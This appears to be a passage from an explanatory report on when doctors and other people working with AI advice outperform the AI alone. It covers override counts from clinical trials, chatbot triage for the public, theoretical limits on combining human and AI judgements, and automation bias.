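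Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, provide enough detail to count the overrides. Their 46 physicians answered multiple-choice questions about skin disease, saw an AI's answer with its sources, and could then change their minds. The study was not randomised, since everyone answered first without the AI and then with it. Of 736 answers, the physicians alone got 521 right (70.8%), the AI alone 644 (87.5%) and the physicians with the AI 608 (82.6%). The sums have the same form as in the invented example of 100 scans:

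- Physicians with AI = physicians alone + errors corrected − right answers abandoned = 521 + 110 − 23 = 608
- Physicians with AI = AI alone + correct overrides − wrong overrides = 644 + 31 − 67 = 608

If the physicians had settled every disagreement correctly, they would have got 692 right, or 94%. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer 64% of the time, and when they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer 65% of the time. But the first situation arose 171 times and the second only 48 times, so rejecting good advice led to far more errors than accepting bad advice. With an AI this accurate, physicians have to be much better than these were at choosing which advice to reject before their overrides improve the result.

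Earlier trials show the same ranking. UVA Health's *Does AI Improve Doctors' Diagnoses?* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians, half of them using ChatGPT Plus, diagnosed complex written cases. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested having the AI give the first opinion and having it give the second.

| Study | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
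|---|---|---|---|
| Complex cases, UVA Health | 73.7% | 76.3% | over 92% |
| Two procedures, Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% and 85% | 90% |
| Skin disease, Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| Kidney disease, Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

Doctors using a chatbot did as well as the chatbot alone in a trial on what to do after a diagnosis, such as whether to biopsy a mass at once or order more scans first. Cohen reports in *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* that the 46 doctors with the chatbot and the chatbot alone both did better than 46 doctors who had only internet searches and medical references. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a test of AI second opinions, the doctors with the chatbot also took longer.

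How much AI improves on unaided doctors depends partly on what other resources those doctors can use. In the 2024 trial they had Google and medical reference sites, and the AI added less than three points. In the kidney trial they had no such resources. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) also gave them none. Its 13 family doctors talked to simulated patients while an AI listened and suggested diagnoses, and accuracy rose from 62.3% to 74.6%. Part of the gain in trials like these may come from having any help at all.

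The review *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests why doctors gain more from AI in some tasks than in others. When software marks a suspicious region on a mammogram, the doctor can check it by looking. But checking a chatbot's diagnosis of a complicated case takes much the same reasoning as working out the diagnosis from scratch, so a doctor who could not find the answer may not recognise it either. Nobody has tested this hypothesis directly, but it would explain why kidney specialists turned down so many correct suggestions.

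In all of these trials, the "AI alone" relied on people who had already examined the patient, chosen the relevant facts and written them up around a single diagnosis. GPT-5's 77.1% therefore measures how well it diagnoses cases that people have prepared, and it could score much lower on the untidy records of a real ward. The doctors would have trouble with those records too, so it isn't clear whether the gap would widen or narrow.

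Evidence from real patients is scarce and of little use for judging whether clinicians with AI advice do better than the AI alone. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a 2025 trial in Kenya in which 103 clinical officers treated 9,691 patients with or without AI help. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group, a difference that was not significant before or after adjustment. The trial had no group treated by the AI alone, so it cannot show whether the officers improved on the AI.

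### Members of the public with a chatbot

Patients increasingly consult an AI before they see a doctor, and then they have the final say. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,298 UK adults in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. The paper appeared in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, but the experiment ran from August to October 2024 and used the chatbots GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+.

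Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a persistent headache, and agreed on the right level of care for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could be relevant. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to one of the three chatbots or to a control group, which could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Participants had to choose the level of care and name the conditions they based their choice on.

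Bean and colleagues also gave the full scenarios directly to the chatbots. In another test, they replaced the participants with an AI that played the patient and consulted the chatbots.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| AI "patients" consulting the chatbots | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People consulting the chatbots | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

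The people with chatbots did not even achieve augmentation, because they chose the right level of care about as often as the control group and were worse at naming relevant conditions.

The transcripts show that performance dropped at two points, the first before participants had made a decision. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only about 69% of the conversations, compared with 94.9% when they had the full scenario. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out necessary information, and the participant supplied more in only seven of those. The chatbots also gave inconsistent advice. When two people described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

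The second loss came when people decided which of the chatbots' suggestions to believe. A relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations, but under 34.5% of final answers included one. The chatbots mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions in people's final answers, 38.7% were correct, so people did little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

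Only the second loss concerns who has the final say. A chatbot with authority to choose the level of care would still have lacked information about symptoms the patient never mentioned. When AI patients took the place of people, they also named far fewer relevant conditions than the chatbots did with the full scenario, which confirms that the conversation itself was a problem. But the AI patients chose the level of care as well as the chatbots alone did, while people did clearly worse.

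The scoring probably exaggerates the gap in naming conditions, because an answer counted as right if it included any condition on the doctors' list, with no penalty for wrong ones. That favours long lists, and people named only 1.33 conditions on average. The chatbots are also two years old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but are unsure whether their users would also do better or the gap would grow.

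### Did the experiments give people a fair chance?

A doctor who never learns which of her diagnoses were right has little chance to learn when to trust the software. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* that most experiments put people in this position. They reviewed the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and coded whether participants had a chance to learn. Participants typically worked through about 30 cases in one session, without practice or being told the right answers. Only 10 of the 74 papers included outcome feedback, where participants learn the correct answers as they go along.

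Berger and colleagues then estimated synergy with and without feedback. Each of their credible intervals has a 95% probability of containing the true value under their statistical model.

| What participants received | Synergy (g) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| AI explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
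| AI explanations with feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The only clear result in the table is that people who got explanations without feedback did worse than the AI alone. When people got both, the estimate is positive, but the interval includes zero. There is stronger evidence that feedback makes a difference when people also get explanations, at 0.60 (0 to 0.94). Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Plausibly, explanations help once people have learned which ones tend to accompany right answers, and otherwise just make the AI sound convincing.

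The estimate for explanations with feedback rests on 24 comparisons from only four papers, whose tasks included predicting reoffending, classifying product reviews and labelling images. Something else about these studies could have produced the better results, since none of the 74 papers compared the same task with and without feedback. Berger and colleagues say that their findings are correlational and that experiments would have to vary feedback directly to show that it causes synergy.

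Feedback may improve people's decisions without helping them do better than the AI alone. In three data sets that recorded every decision, Berger and colleagues found that participants learned to side with a better-performing AI when they had informative signals. In the scan example, this would move the doctor towards the software's 90 correct diagnoses, which she could also reach by approving every recommendation. To get more than 90 right, she would have to learn which recommendations to reject.

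Feedback is also easier to provide in an experiment than in a hospital. If the doctor sends a patient home and the spot turns out to be cancer, the doctor may find out a year later or never. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that late or unreliable feedback teaches people little. So their argument gives more hope for jobs where people soon learn whether they were right, such as forecasting next week's sales.

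Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, raise a more basic objection. They argue that researchers can call a decision flawed only if a perfectly rational person could have worked out the best choice from what participants were told. This requires three things:

- Participants must know the possible answers and the possible states of the world.
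- They must know how the researchers will score their choices, including how bad each kind of error is.
- They must have enough information to work out how likely each state is, given what they see.

For example, suppose an experiment tells participants that software correctly classifies 90% of people with cancer and 90% of people without it, but not how common cancer is among the cases. If 10 people in 1,000 have cancer, the software correctly flags 9 of them and wrongly flags 99 people without it, so a "cancer" label is right only about 8% of the time. If 500 in 1,000 have it, the same label is right 90% of the time. Without knowing how common cancer is, participants can't tell whether rejecting the label is a good decision.

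Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. In 39 of them the tasks had right answers, and all 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of the 39 gave participants enough information to identify the best choice in at least one condition, and 7 did so in every condition. Berger and colleagues note that some of the studies behind the 2024 meta-analysis also gave participants too little information.

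This is a strong objection to the claim that people use AI irrationally, but a weaker one to the claim that teams do worse than the AI alone. Hullman and colleagues accept that a properly randomised experiment can show that one condition produced more accurate decisions than another, even if participants lacked information. In the fake-review task, people with the AI scored 69% and the AI alone scored 73%, whatever caused the difference.

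The objection does matter for deciding what to do about the loss. If people reject good advice out of stubbornness, a hospital might have to take the decision away from them. But if they reject it because nobody has told them how often a "cancer" label is correct for patients like theirs, the hospital could start by telling them.

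## When can a human with the final say improve on the AI?

As the example of the 100 scans showed, a doctor does better than her software only if her overrides fix more errors than they cause. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) state this condition precisely in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* and check it against seven clinical datasets.

### Eight ways a case can go

Campagner and colleagues describe each case with three digits, which show whether the person's first judgement, the AI's answer and the final decision were right (1) or wrong (0). In a 101 case, the doctor was right, the AI was wrong, and the doctor kept her own answer. The table gives all eight patterns, with counts from a study of radiologists diagnosing knee injuries on MRI scans and another of endoscopists diagnosing abnormal tissue in the bowel from video clips.

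| Pattern | What happened | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | Both wrong, and the final decision too | 82 | 1,126 |
| 001 | Both wrong, but the final decision right | 1 | 245 |
| 010 | Wrong override: the person kept a wrong answer | 238 | 251 |
| 011 | The person accepted the AI's correction | 46 | 827 |
| 100 | The person gave up a right answer | 21 | 540 |
| 101 | Correct override: the person kept a right answer | 202 | 954 |
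| 110 | Both right, but the final decision wrong | 11 | 173 |
| 111 | Both right, and the final decision too | 947 | 6,464 |

If P(101) is the share of cases with the pattern 101, and so on, then:

- Team accuracy = P(001) + P(011) + P(101) + P(111)
- AI accuracy = P(010) + P(011) + P(110) + P(111)

The patterns 011 and 111 appear in both lines, so they cancel when we subtract:

- Team − AI = [P(101) − P(010)] − [P(110) − P(001)]

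The same steps with the person's first judgement give:

- Team − person = [P(011) − P(100)] − [P(110) − P(001)]

The last bracket, which is the same in both lines, covers the unusual cases in which the person and the AI agreed but the final decision was the opposite. If people never abandon an answer they share with the AI, this bracket is zero, and the identities reduce to the sums used earlier for the 100 scans.

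Synergy requires both differences to be positive. Leaving the odd cases aside, this means that most of the person's overrides must be correct, and so must most of the answers she adopts from the AI. Settling most disagreements correctly is not enough. People in the fake-review experiment did that, but most of their overrides were wrong.

If the AI is more accurate than the person alone, a team that beats the AI also beats the person, so whether the team beats both depends only on the person's overrides.

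With the knee scans, the radiologists made 202 correct overrides and 238 wrong ones:

- Team − AI = (202 − 238) − (11 − 1) = −46 of 1,548 decisions

The team was right 77% of the time and the AI alone 80%. The endoscopists made 954 correct overrides and only 251 wrong ones:

- Team − AI = (954 − 251) − (173 − 245) = +775 of 10,580 decisions
- Team − person = (827 − 540) − (173 − 245) = +359 of 10,580 decisions

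This team was right 80% of the time, which beat both the AI (73%) and the endoscopists' first judgements (77%).

### Why four of the seven teams fell short

Synergy appeared in three of the seven datasets.

| Dataset | Person alone | AI alone | Team | Correct overrides | Wrong overrides | Type of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 | Simulated |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 | Simulated |
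| Endoscopy, risk of bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 | Simulated |
| Endoscopy, inflamed small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 | Simulated |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 | Simulated |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 | Real |
| Colorectal endoscopy | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 | Real |

The clinicians were more accurate than the AI in the three successful cases and less accurate in the other four. The 2024 meta-analysis found the same pattern across many more tasks.

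Campagner and colleagues' counts suggest that clinicians lost to the AI in these four datasets because they usually kept their own answers, even when they were wrong. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer only 16% to 41% of the time. Campagner and colleagues call the four failures a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but clinicians who were right when the AI was wrong kept their answer 85% to 91% of the time, so the AI hardly discouraged them. The endoscopists in the colorectal study changed their answers more often in both situations. They kept 64% of their right answers when the AI was wrong and gave up 77% of their wrong answers when it was right.

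All four failures involved a simulated AI, whose answers researchers had prepared in advance. Its mistakes may be harder or easier to spot than those of a real AI. Both real AIs were part of a team that achieved synergy, but two systems are too few to support a general claim. The nine-point gain on spinal X-rays is also less certain than it looks. Seven orthopaedists reading 12 images would produce 84 judgements, but the count is 288, so many of them must be related in some way. The colorectal study is much larger, and its counts are consistent.

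In every study, clinicians gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, which may have made them reluctant to change their minds. They also looked at each case twice, the second time always with the AI, so some of their improvement on their first judgement could come simply from looking again.

### Where a person's advantage can come from

An override is correct only when the person is right and the AI is wrong. *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2024) traces such cases to two sources. The person may have information that the AI lacks, or may be better at interpreting information that both have. The paper reports an experiment on each source.

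The experiment on information used an AI trained to estimate house prices from the street, city, floor area and numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. The 101 participants valued 15 houses, first alone and then after seeing the AI's estimate with its range of uncertainty. All had the same data as the AI, and about half also saw a photograph of each house.

| Average error | Without photograph | With photograph |
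|---|---|---|
| People alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| AI alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |
| People with the AI | $160,095 | $148,009 |

Only the people who saw photographs of the houses reliably improved on the AI. They were much less accurate than the AI on their own, so a person can improve on an AI without being the better judge. They could start from the AI's estimate and raise it for an attractive house or lower it for a shabby one. A doctor choosing between "cancer" and "not cancer" can't make a small adjustment like that, which may be one reason the clinicians needed to be better than the AI before they could improve on it.

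The photograph also helped people make better use of what they knew. Hemmer and colleagues calculated how much the AI's error would shrink if someone always picked the better of the human and AI estimates. People achieved 34% of that possible reduction without the photograph and 45% with it. Knowing exactly what the AI had not seen may have helped them judge when to depart from its estimate.

In the experiment on ability, 144 people sorted distorted pictures into 16 categories such as dog, car and aeroplane. One group worked with an ordinary image classifier, and the other with a complementary classifier, which the researchers had trained to do well on pictures people find hard, though it did worse on some easy ones. Each classifier got 4 of the 15 test pictures wrong, and people alone got about 30% wrong. People made errors on 24.7% of pictures with the ordinary classifier and 14.6% with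 the complementary one.

The complementary classifier made mistakes that people could recognise. Cases where the person was right and the AI was wrong rose from 6% to 25% of the total, and people kept their right answer in 89% of these cases, compared with 58% before. They also overrode the AI more often when it was right, perhaps because seeing it fail on easy pictures made them doubt it on hard ones, but the gain was larger than the loss.

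This suggests that a hospital choosing software for its doctors shouldn't simply buy the most accurate product. On the full set of test pictures, the complementary classifier made errors on 34%, compared with 27% for the other classifier. The comparison somewhat favors the complementary classifier, because the researchers picked 15 pictures on which the two scored equally but made different mistakes. On a random sample, its own error rate would have been seven points higher than the other's.

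### Broken legs

In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl gave the best-known example of private information. Suppose a formula predicts that a professor will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should ignore the formula. In a broken-leg case, the human knows a decisive fact that the algorithm does not take into account. In the lung scan example, the doctor might know that the suspicious spot is a scar from an operation missing from the software's records.

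Campagner and colleagues formalise Meehl's broken-leg idea by requiring that the person be right in some cases where the AI is wrong. This is too weak, since a doctor who diagnosed by tossing a coin would meet the requirement. Meehl's idea also requires that the person can tell a case is an exception before anyone knows the outcome.

Their condition on overrides comes closer. They write that people must identify real broken legs more often than they fabricate exceptions. This is demanding. Suppose that 10 scans in 1,000 show such a scar, that the software gets all 10 wrong, and that the doctor catches every one. Suppose she also imagines an exception in 30 ordinary scans, on which the software is right 90% of the time. Her overrides there are wrong 27 times and right 3 times by luck, which brings her total to 13 correct overrides and 27 wrong ones. The patients would have been better off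 if she had never intervened. With 10 real exceptions to catch, her overrides help overall only if she imagines at most 12 others.

Doctors know things the software doesn't, but most of what they know about a patient isn't decisive. The broken-leg argument therefore supports giving a human the final say only if that person overrules the software sparingly.

### What no method of combining can guarantee

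If the doctor can't rely on decisive facts, she needs some other way to decide how much to trust the software. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, examine which ways could work. They divide cases into kinds, such as clear and blurred images, and treat the team's average error on each kind as a mixture of the person's error and the algorithm's. The weight on the person can differ from one kind to another. They prove that synergy is impossible in each of these situations:

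- The person's error is the same for every kind of case, and so is the algorithm's.
- One of them is at least as good as the other on every kind of case.
- The person gets the same weight on every kind of case.

The reason is visible in a short formula. If w is the person's weight, then:

- Team error − algorithm's error = average of w × (person's error − algorithm's error)

The team beats the algorithm only if this average is negative, so the person's weight has to be concentrated on cases where her errors are smaller than the algorithm's. That can't happen if she is never better than the algorithm, or if her judgment gets the same weight in every case.

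In one worked example, a doctor and an algorithm grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5. The doctor is off by 0.75 grades on average and the algorithm by 0.50. Two kinds of patient, A and B, are equally common, and the doctor's opinion gets a weight of 0.25 for A and 0.75 for B.

| | Doctor's error | Algorithm's error | Team's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Similar strengths:** A | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
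| B | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| **Contrasting strengths:** A | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

In both versions, the doctor trusts the algorithm sensibly, giving it more weight on the patients it grades better. But the differences between her and the algorithm are large enough for the team to beat the algorithm only in the second version. Sensible trust is also necessary. If the doctor in the first version relied mostly on herself for A (weight 0.9 on her own judgment) and mostly on the algorithm for B (weight 0.1 on her own judgment), the team's error would be 0.79, worse than either the doctor's or the algorithm's alone.

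The rule against fixed weights is compatible with the earlier finding that a simple average of 110 and 94 can beat both estimates, because Donahue and colleagues assume that the team's error on each kind of case lies between the person's and the algorithm's. This assumption rules out errors in opposite directions that cancel out. Their result therefore applies better to choosing between two diagnoses than to combining two numbers.

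Under the same assumption, synergy can't reduce errors for every kind of patient compared with the doctor alone. Synergy requires that the doctor grade some patients better than the algorithm does, and for those patients the team can at best match her. In the second version, the average error for B patients rises from 0.35 to 0.46. If B patients were mostly from one ethnic group, the hospital would have raised its overall accuracy while grading that group less accurately. The doctor could avoid this by ignoring the algorithm for B patients. Their error would then stay at 0.35, and the team's average would fall to about 0.40.

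A doctor who doesn't know which kind of case she has can't always make up for it by considering how sure she and the software each are. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) assume that everyone's probabilities are calibrated, so that of all the scans to which the doctor gives an 80% chance of cancer, exactly 80% turn out to be cancer. They prove that any fixed rule for turning the two probabilities into a yes or no will, in some situations, do worse than the less accurate of the doctor and the software, unless the rule practically always follows the same one.

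An invented set of 100 scans makes this concrete:

| Scans | Doctor's probability | Software's probability | Actual cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80% | 80% | 40 |
| 40 | 30% | 30% | 15 |
| 10 | 80% | 30% | 0 |
| 10 | 30% | 80% | 0 |

Suppose the human and the AI read the same 100 scans and both are calibrated. Each gives an 80% chance of cancer to 50 scans, of which 40 show cancer, and a 30% chance to the other 50, of which 15 do. Alone, each diagnoses 75 scans correctly. They disagree on 20 scans, none of which shows cancer. If they follow whoever is more confident, they diagnose cancer in all 20, because 80% is further from 50% than 30% is. The pair then gets only 65 scans right. Averaging the two probabilities gives 55% on those 20 scans, which leads to the same mistakes.

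The doctor's "80%" is accurate across all the scans she gives it to, but far too high for the ones where the software disagrees with her. To correct it, she would need to know how past disagreements turned out. A department that recorded them would see that these scans never showed cancer, and a doctor who used that record would get 85 right.

Peng and colleagues attribute the success of combined judgements elsewhere, such as in juries and machine learning, to independent errors and learned experience of this kind. They also find one safe rule that needs neither, which is to follow one party unless the other is completely certain. Someone who is calibrated and completely certain is never wrong, so such an override can't do harm. A genuine broken leg is such a case. But being 95% sure is not enough, and people who feel certain are sometimes mistaken.

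The theorem is a worst-case result, so it shows that no rule is safe everywhere but does not show that every rule usually fails. It also covers only people who see just two probabilities. A doctor who disagrees with the software can look at the scan again, ask the patient another question or order a test. These options are a better reason to involve her than any skill at weighing percentages.

### Counting the same evidence twice

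Another problem is that the doctor and the software often look at the same image, so the doctor can count the same evidence twice. Suppose that cancer and no cancer are equally likely beforehand, and that the image favours cancer by odds of 4 to 1. The doctor and the software should each put the probability of cancer at 80%. If the doctor treats the software's opinion as separate evidence, she multiplies the odds, gets 16 to 1, and raises her estimate to 94%. The right answer is still 80%, because both opinions are based on the same image. If she operates without a biopsy whenever her estimate is above 90%, she will skip a biopsy that she should have ordered.

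Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, use it to work out when a person should have an AI's advice at all. They first show that the benefit of advice has two parts:

- Benefit of advice = value of the AI's new information − cost of the person's mistakes in using it

Informative advice makes a person's decisions worse if the harm from misusing it outweighs the value of its information. This can't happen to someone who combines evidence perfectly, since she could ignore advice that adds nothing.

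In one model, many small clues point towards an unknown quantity, such as the size of a tumour. The person sees some of the clues and the AI sees others, with some overlap. Each forms the best estimate from the clues they have. The person then combines the two estimates, weighting them as if the person and the AI had no clues in common.

Let p be the precision of what everyone knew beforehand, h the precision of the person's clues and a that of the AI's. Precision is one divided by the variance of the error, so higher is better. Let λ be the share of the AI's clues that the person already has, and let T = p + h + a. The expected squared errors are:

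- Person alone: 1/(p + h)
- AI alone: 1/(p + a)
- Person with the AI: 1/T + 2λa/T²

The term with λ is the loss from overlap. If we set p and h to 1, an AI precision of 2 means that the AI's clues are twice as precise as the person's. The following advice is based on the formulas with these values.

| Share of the AI's clues the person already has | Leave the person alone | Let the AI advise the person | Let the AI decide |
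|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Never | Below 2.56 | Above 2.56 |
| 50% | Never | Below 1.41 | Above 1.41 |
| 67% | Below 0.67 | 0.67 to 1.11 | Above 1.11 |
| 75% or more | Below 1 | Never | Above 1 |

When a person and an AI have mostly different information, even a weak AI helps, and it is best for the AI to advise and the person to decide until the AI is much better than the person. When they have mostly the same information, there is little or no stage at which they should work together. A hospital in that case should rely on the doctor until the software outperforms her, and then on the software.

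Amin and colleagues conclude that automation eventually becomes the best choice as AI improves, unless people get better at using it. Their model supports this only where the AI has access to rich information, such as test results and records, or where that information keeps growing because hospitals record more. If most of what the doctor knows is inaccessible to the AI, the AI can use everything it has access to and still not reach the point at which it should decide alone.

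Unlike many real doctors, the people in the model give the AI's opinion too much credit as independent support. The kidney specialists described earlier made the opposite mistake, rejecting about half of the right diagnoses that could have corrected them. The general argument still holds, because the cost in the formula covers any misuse of advice, including dismissing it. But the thresholds in the table apply only to correlation neglect, and nobody has measured the overlap between doctors and their software well enough to say which row applies to a given hospital.

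Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, consider a person who doesn't know how good an AI is and wants advice that is sure to help. If the AI's errors tend to go in the opposite direction to hers, she is guaranteed to improve on her own judgement by giving the AI's advice a little weight. If they tend to go in the same direction, the guarantee requires her to be less accurate or the AI to be more accurate. Byun and Wilder compared forecasts by people with forecasts by GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, and found that the errors tended to go in the same direction. The correlation between human and AI errors was 0.22 for predicting the results of social science experiments and 0.96 for questions about future events.

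The higher figure probably exaggerates the problem. A simple rescaling cut the error in the human forecasts on those questions by more than two-thirds, so people and AI may have misjudged the scale in the same way. Byun and Wilder also tried prompts that told the AI to argue against the obvious view or look for what people miss, but only 1 of 12 combinations of prompt and task made the human and AI errors go in opposite directions.

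### What happens as the AI becomes more accurate

A more accurate AI leaves the doctor fewer errors to catch and more right answers to spoil. The override counts show how much better her judgement has to become. Her correct overrides are the scans on which only she is right, times the chance that she keeps her answer. Her wrong overrides are the scans on which only the AI is right, times the chance that she keeps her answer there. So she improves on the AI only if:

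- (chance she keeps a right answer) ÷ (chance she keeps a wrong one) > (scans only the AI gets right) ÷ (scans only she gets right)

The left side measures how well she can tell good disagreements from bad ones. The right side grows quickly as the AI improves. For a doctor who is right on 80% of scans and whose errors are unrelated to the AI's, 1,000 scans look like this:

| AI's accuracy | Only the doctor right | Only the AI right | Ratio she needs | Best possible team |
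|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 160 | 160 | 1 | 96% |
| 90% | 80 | 180 | 2.25 | 98% |
| 95% | 40 | 190 | 4.75 | 99% |
| 99% | 8 | 198 | 24.75 | 99.8% |

The endoscopists in the colorectal study achieved a ratio of about 2.7, and the radiologists reading knee scans achieved about 1.1. The physicians in the skin disease study by Chanda and colleagues achieved about 1.8 but needed 3.6, because their AI was right 87.5% of the time. Even the endoscopists' ratio would be too low for a doctor like the one in the table working with an AI that was right 95% of the time. If human and AI errors overlap, the required ratio is even higher, because shared errors reduce both counts by the same amount, which shrinks the smaller count proportionally more.

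*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) shows how little room people can have to improve on an AI. More than 420 online participants answered questions that tested knowledge, careful reading, fact-checking and the detection of deception. Their majority answers were right 49.9% of the time, compared with 68.9% for GPT-5-mini. The majority was right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, which implies that the reverse happened about three times as often.

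The researchers then showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, for the questions on which it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, compared with the AI's 37.7%, a lead of less than one question out of the 122 tested. The improvement came mainly from people adopting correct suggestions. Xu and colleagues found no reliable improvement on questions the AI got wrong.

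These participants were not experts, and people have more opportunity to improve on an AI when the two are equally good. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compares an AI with groups of three people on questions about problems such as deception and bias in AI systems. The groups got 62.5% right and the AI 65.3%. Someone who always chose correctly between the group's answer and the AI's would have scored more than ten points above either. The human errors also correlated less with the AI's (0.41) than a second AI model's errors did (0.60), so people contributed something that another AI could not fully replace. Yet showing people AI assistance changed their accuracy by only a few points, and sometimes lowered it.

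Broken-leg cases are the main reason to think that the table is too pessimistic. Suppose the software becomes perfect at reading images but still has no information about the 10 scars in 1,000 scans. It is then right 99% of the time, and the doctor can recognise all of its remaining errors. She can improve on the software by knowing her patients, without having to judge images better than it does. But she has to override it very sparingly, because wrongly seeing exceptions in 10 of the other 990 scans would cancel everything she adds.

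How long this advantage lasts depends on why the software is improving. If it only gets better at interpreting the same images, the doctor still has information that the software lacks. The doctor would lose this advantage if the software had access to surgical records, just as people would lose much of the advantage they had in valuing houses if the AI could look at photographs.

A hospital can't directly observe which situation it is in. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that researchers can establish synergy only once they know the right answers, and that past synergy may not persist when the AI or its users change. They add that synergy doesn't measure absolute quality, since a poor doctor and poor software can do better together than either does alone and still do badly. Nor does it measure the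 time and other resources the gain requires. In the ulcerative colitis study, the team was 1.6 points more accurate than the clinicians alone. Whether that justifies a second look at every patient depends on how long the look takes and how serious the errors are.

To know whether doctors' overrides help, a hospital therefore needs to record the doctor's first opinion, the software's answer, the final decision and eventually the true diagnosis. It needs to start again when it installs a new version, because overrides that improved on last year's software may be making this year's results worse.

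## Why do people accept wrong recommendations, and what prevents it?

A doctor can correct software only if she suspects it is wrong, and people often don't. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which results in over-reliance when the output is wrong. Researchers worried about this long before modern AI. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* describes flight simulations in which faulty advice led experienced pilots to make dangerous decisions, and a study in which flawed recommendations led radiologists to miss cancers.

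People don't accept everything a machine tells them. In the kidney trial by Bentegeac and colleagues, wrong suggestions almost never led participants to change a right answer to a wrong one. We therefore need to explain why people catch wrong recommendations in some conditions and miss them in others.

### Checking costs effort, and errors are rare

Suppose the doctor needs five minutes to read a scan independently and catches 80% of the software's errors by doing so. If the software is wrong on 10 scans in 100, she finds 8 errors in 500 minutes, or about one an hour. If it is wrong on 1 scan in 100, each error takes her more than ten hours to find. More accurate software therefore makes each check less worthwhile for the doctor, although a missed cancer is just as bad for the patient.

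Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed the human-factors research and traced the problem to attention. Complacency, which means monitoring an automated system too little, appears when other tasks compete for people's attention. Automation bias leads people to miss problems that the machine doesn't flag and to act on its wrong advice. They found both tendencies in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice doesn't cure complacency and that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias. On this account, a doctor may overlook an error because her attention was elsewhere, even if she has no special faith in the software.

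In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) tested how an AI's quality affects people's effort. He hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications, gave some recruiters AI recommendations, and randomly varied how good the AI was. Recruiters with the better AI judged the applications less accurately than those with the worse one. They put in less effort and more often simply took the candidate the AI recommended. The more experienced recruiters accounted for most of the effect.

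If people check less as an AI improves, the team can still become more accurate, because there are fewer errors to catch. Among Dell'Acqua's recruiters, however, the lost effort outweighed the better advice. This was one experiment on one task, and the doctors in the trials described earlier gained a good deal from very accurate AI, so the result is a weak reason for a hospital to choose less accurate software.

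The amount of AI output makes checking harder still. Inc. Russia reports that Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, studied its own staff and found that by August 2026 its AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even an employee in a non-technical job would have needed half the working day to read everything their agents produced. A Drexel University professor cited in the article adds that an AI can work reliably for months, so employees get used to checks that rarely change anything. Their employer still expects them to step in when the AI fails.

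### The first answer shapes what people look for

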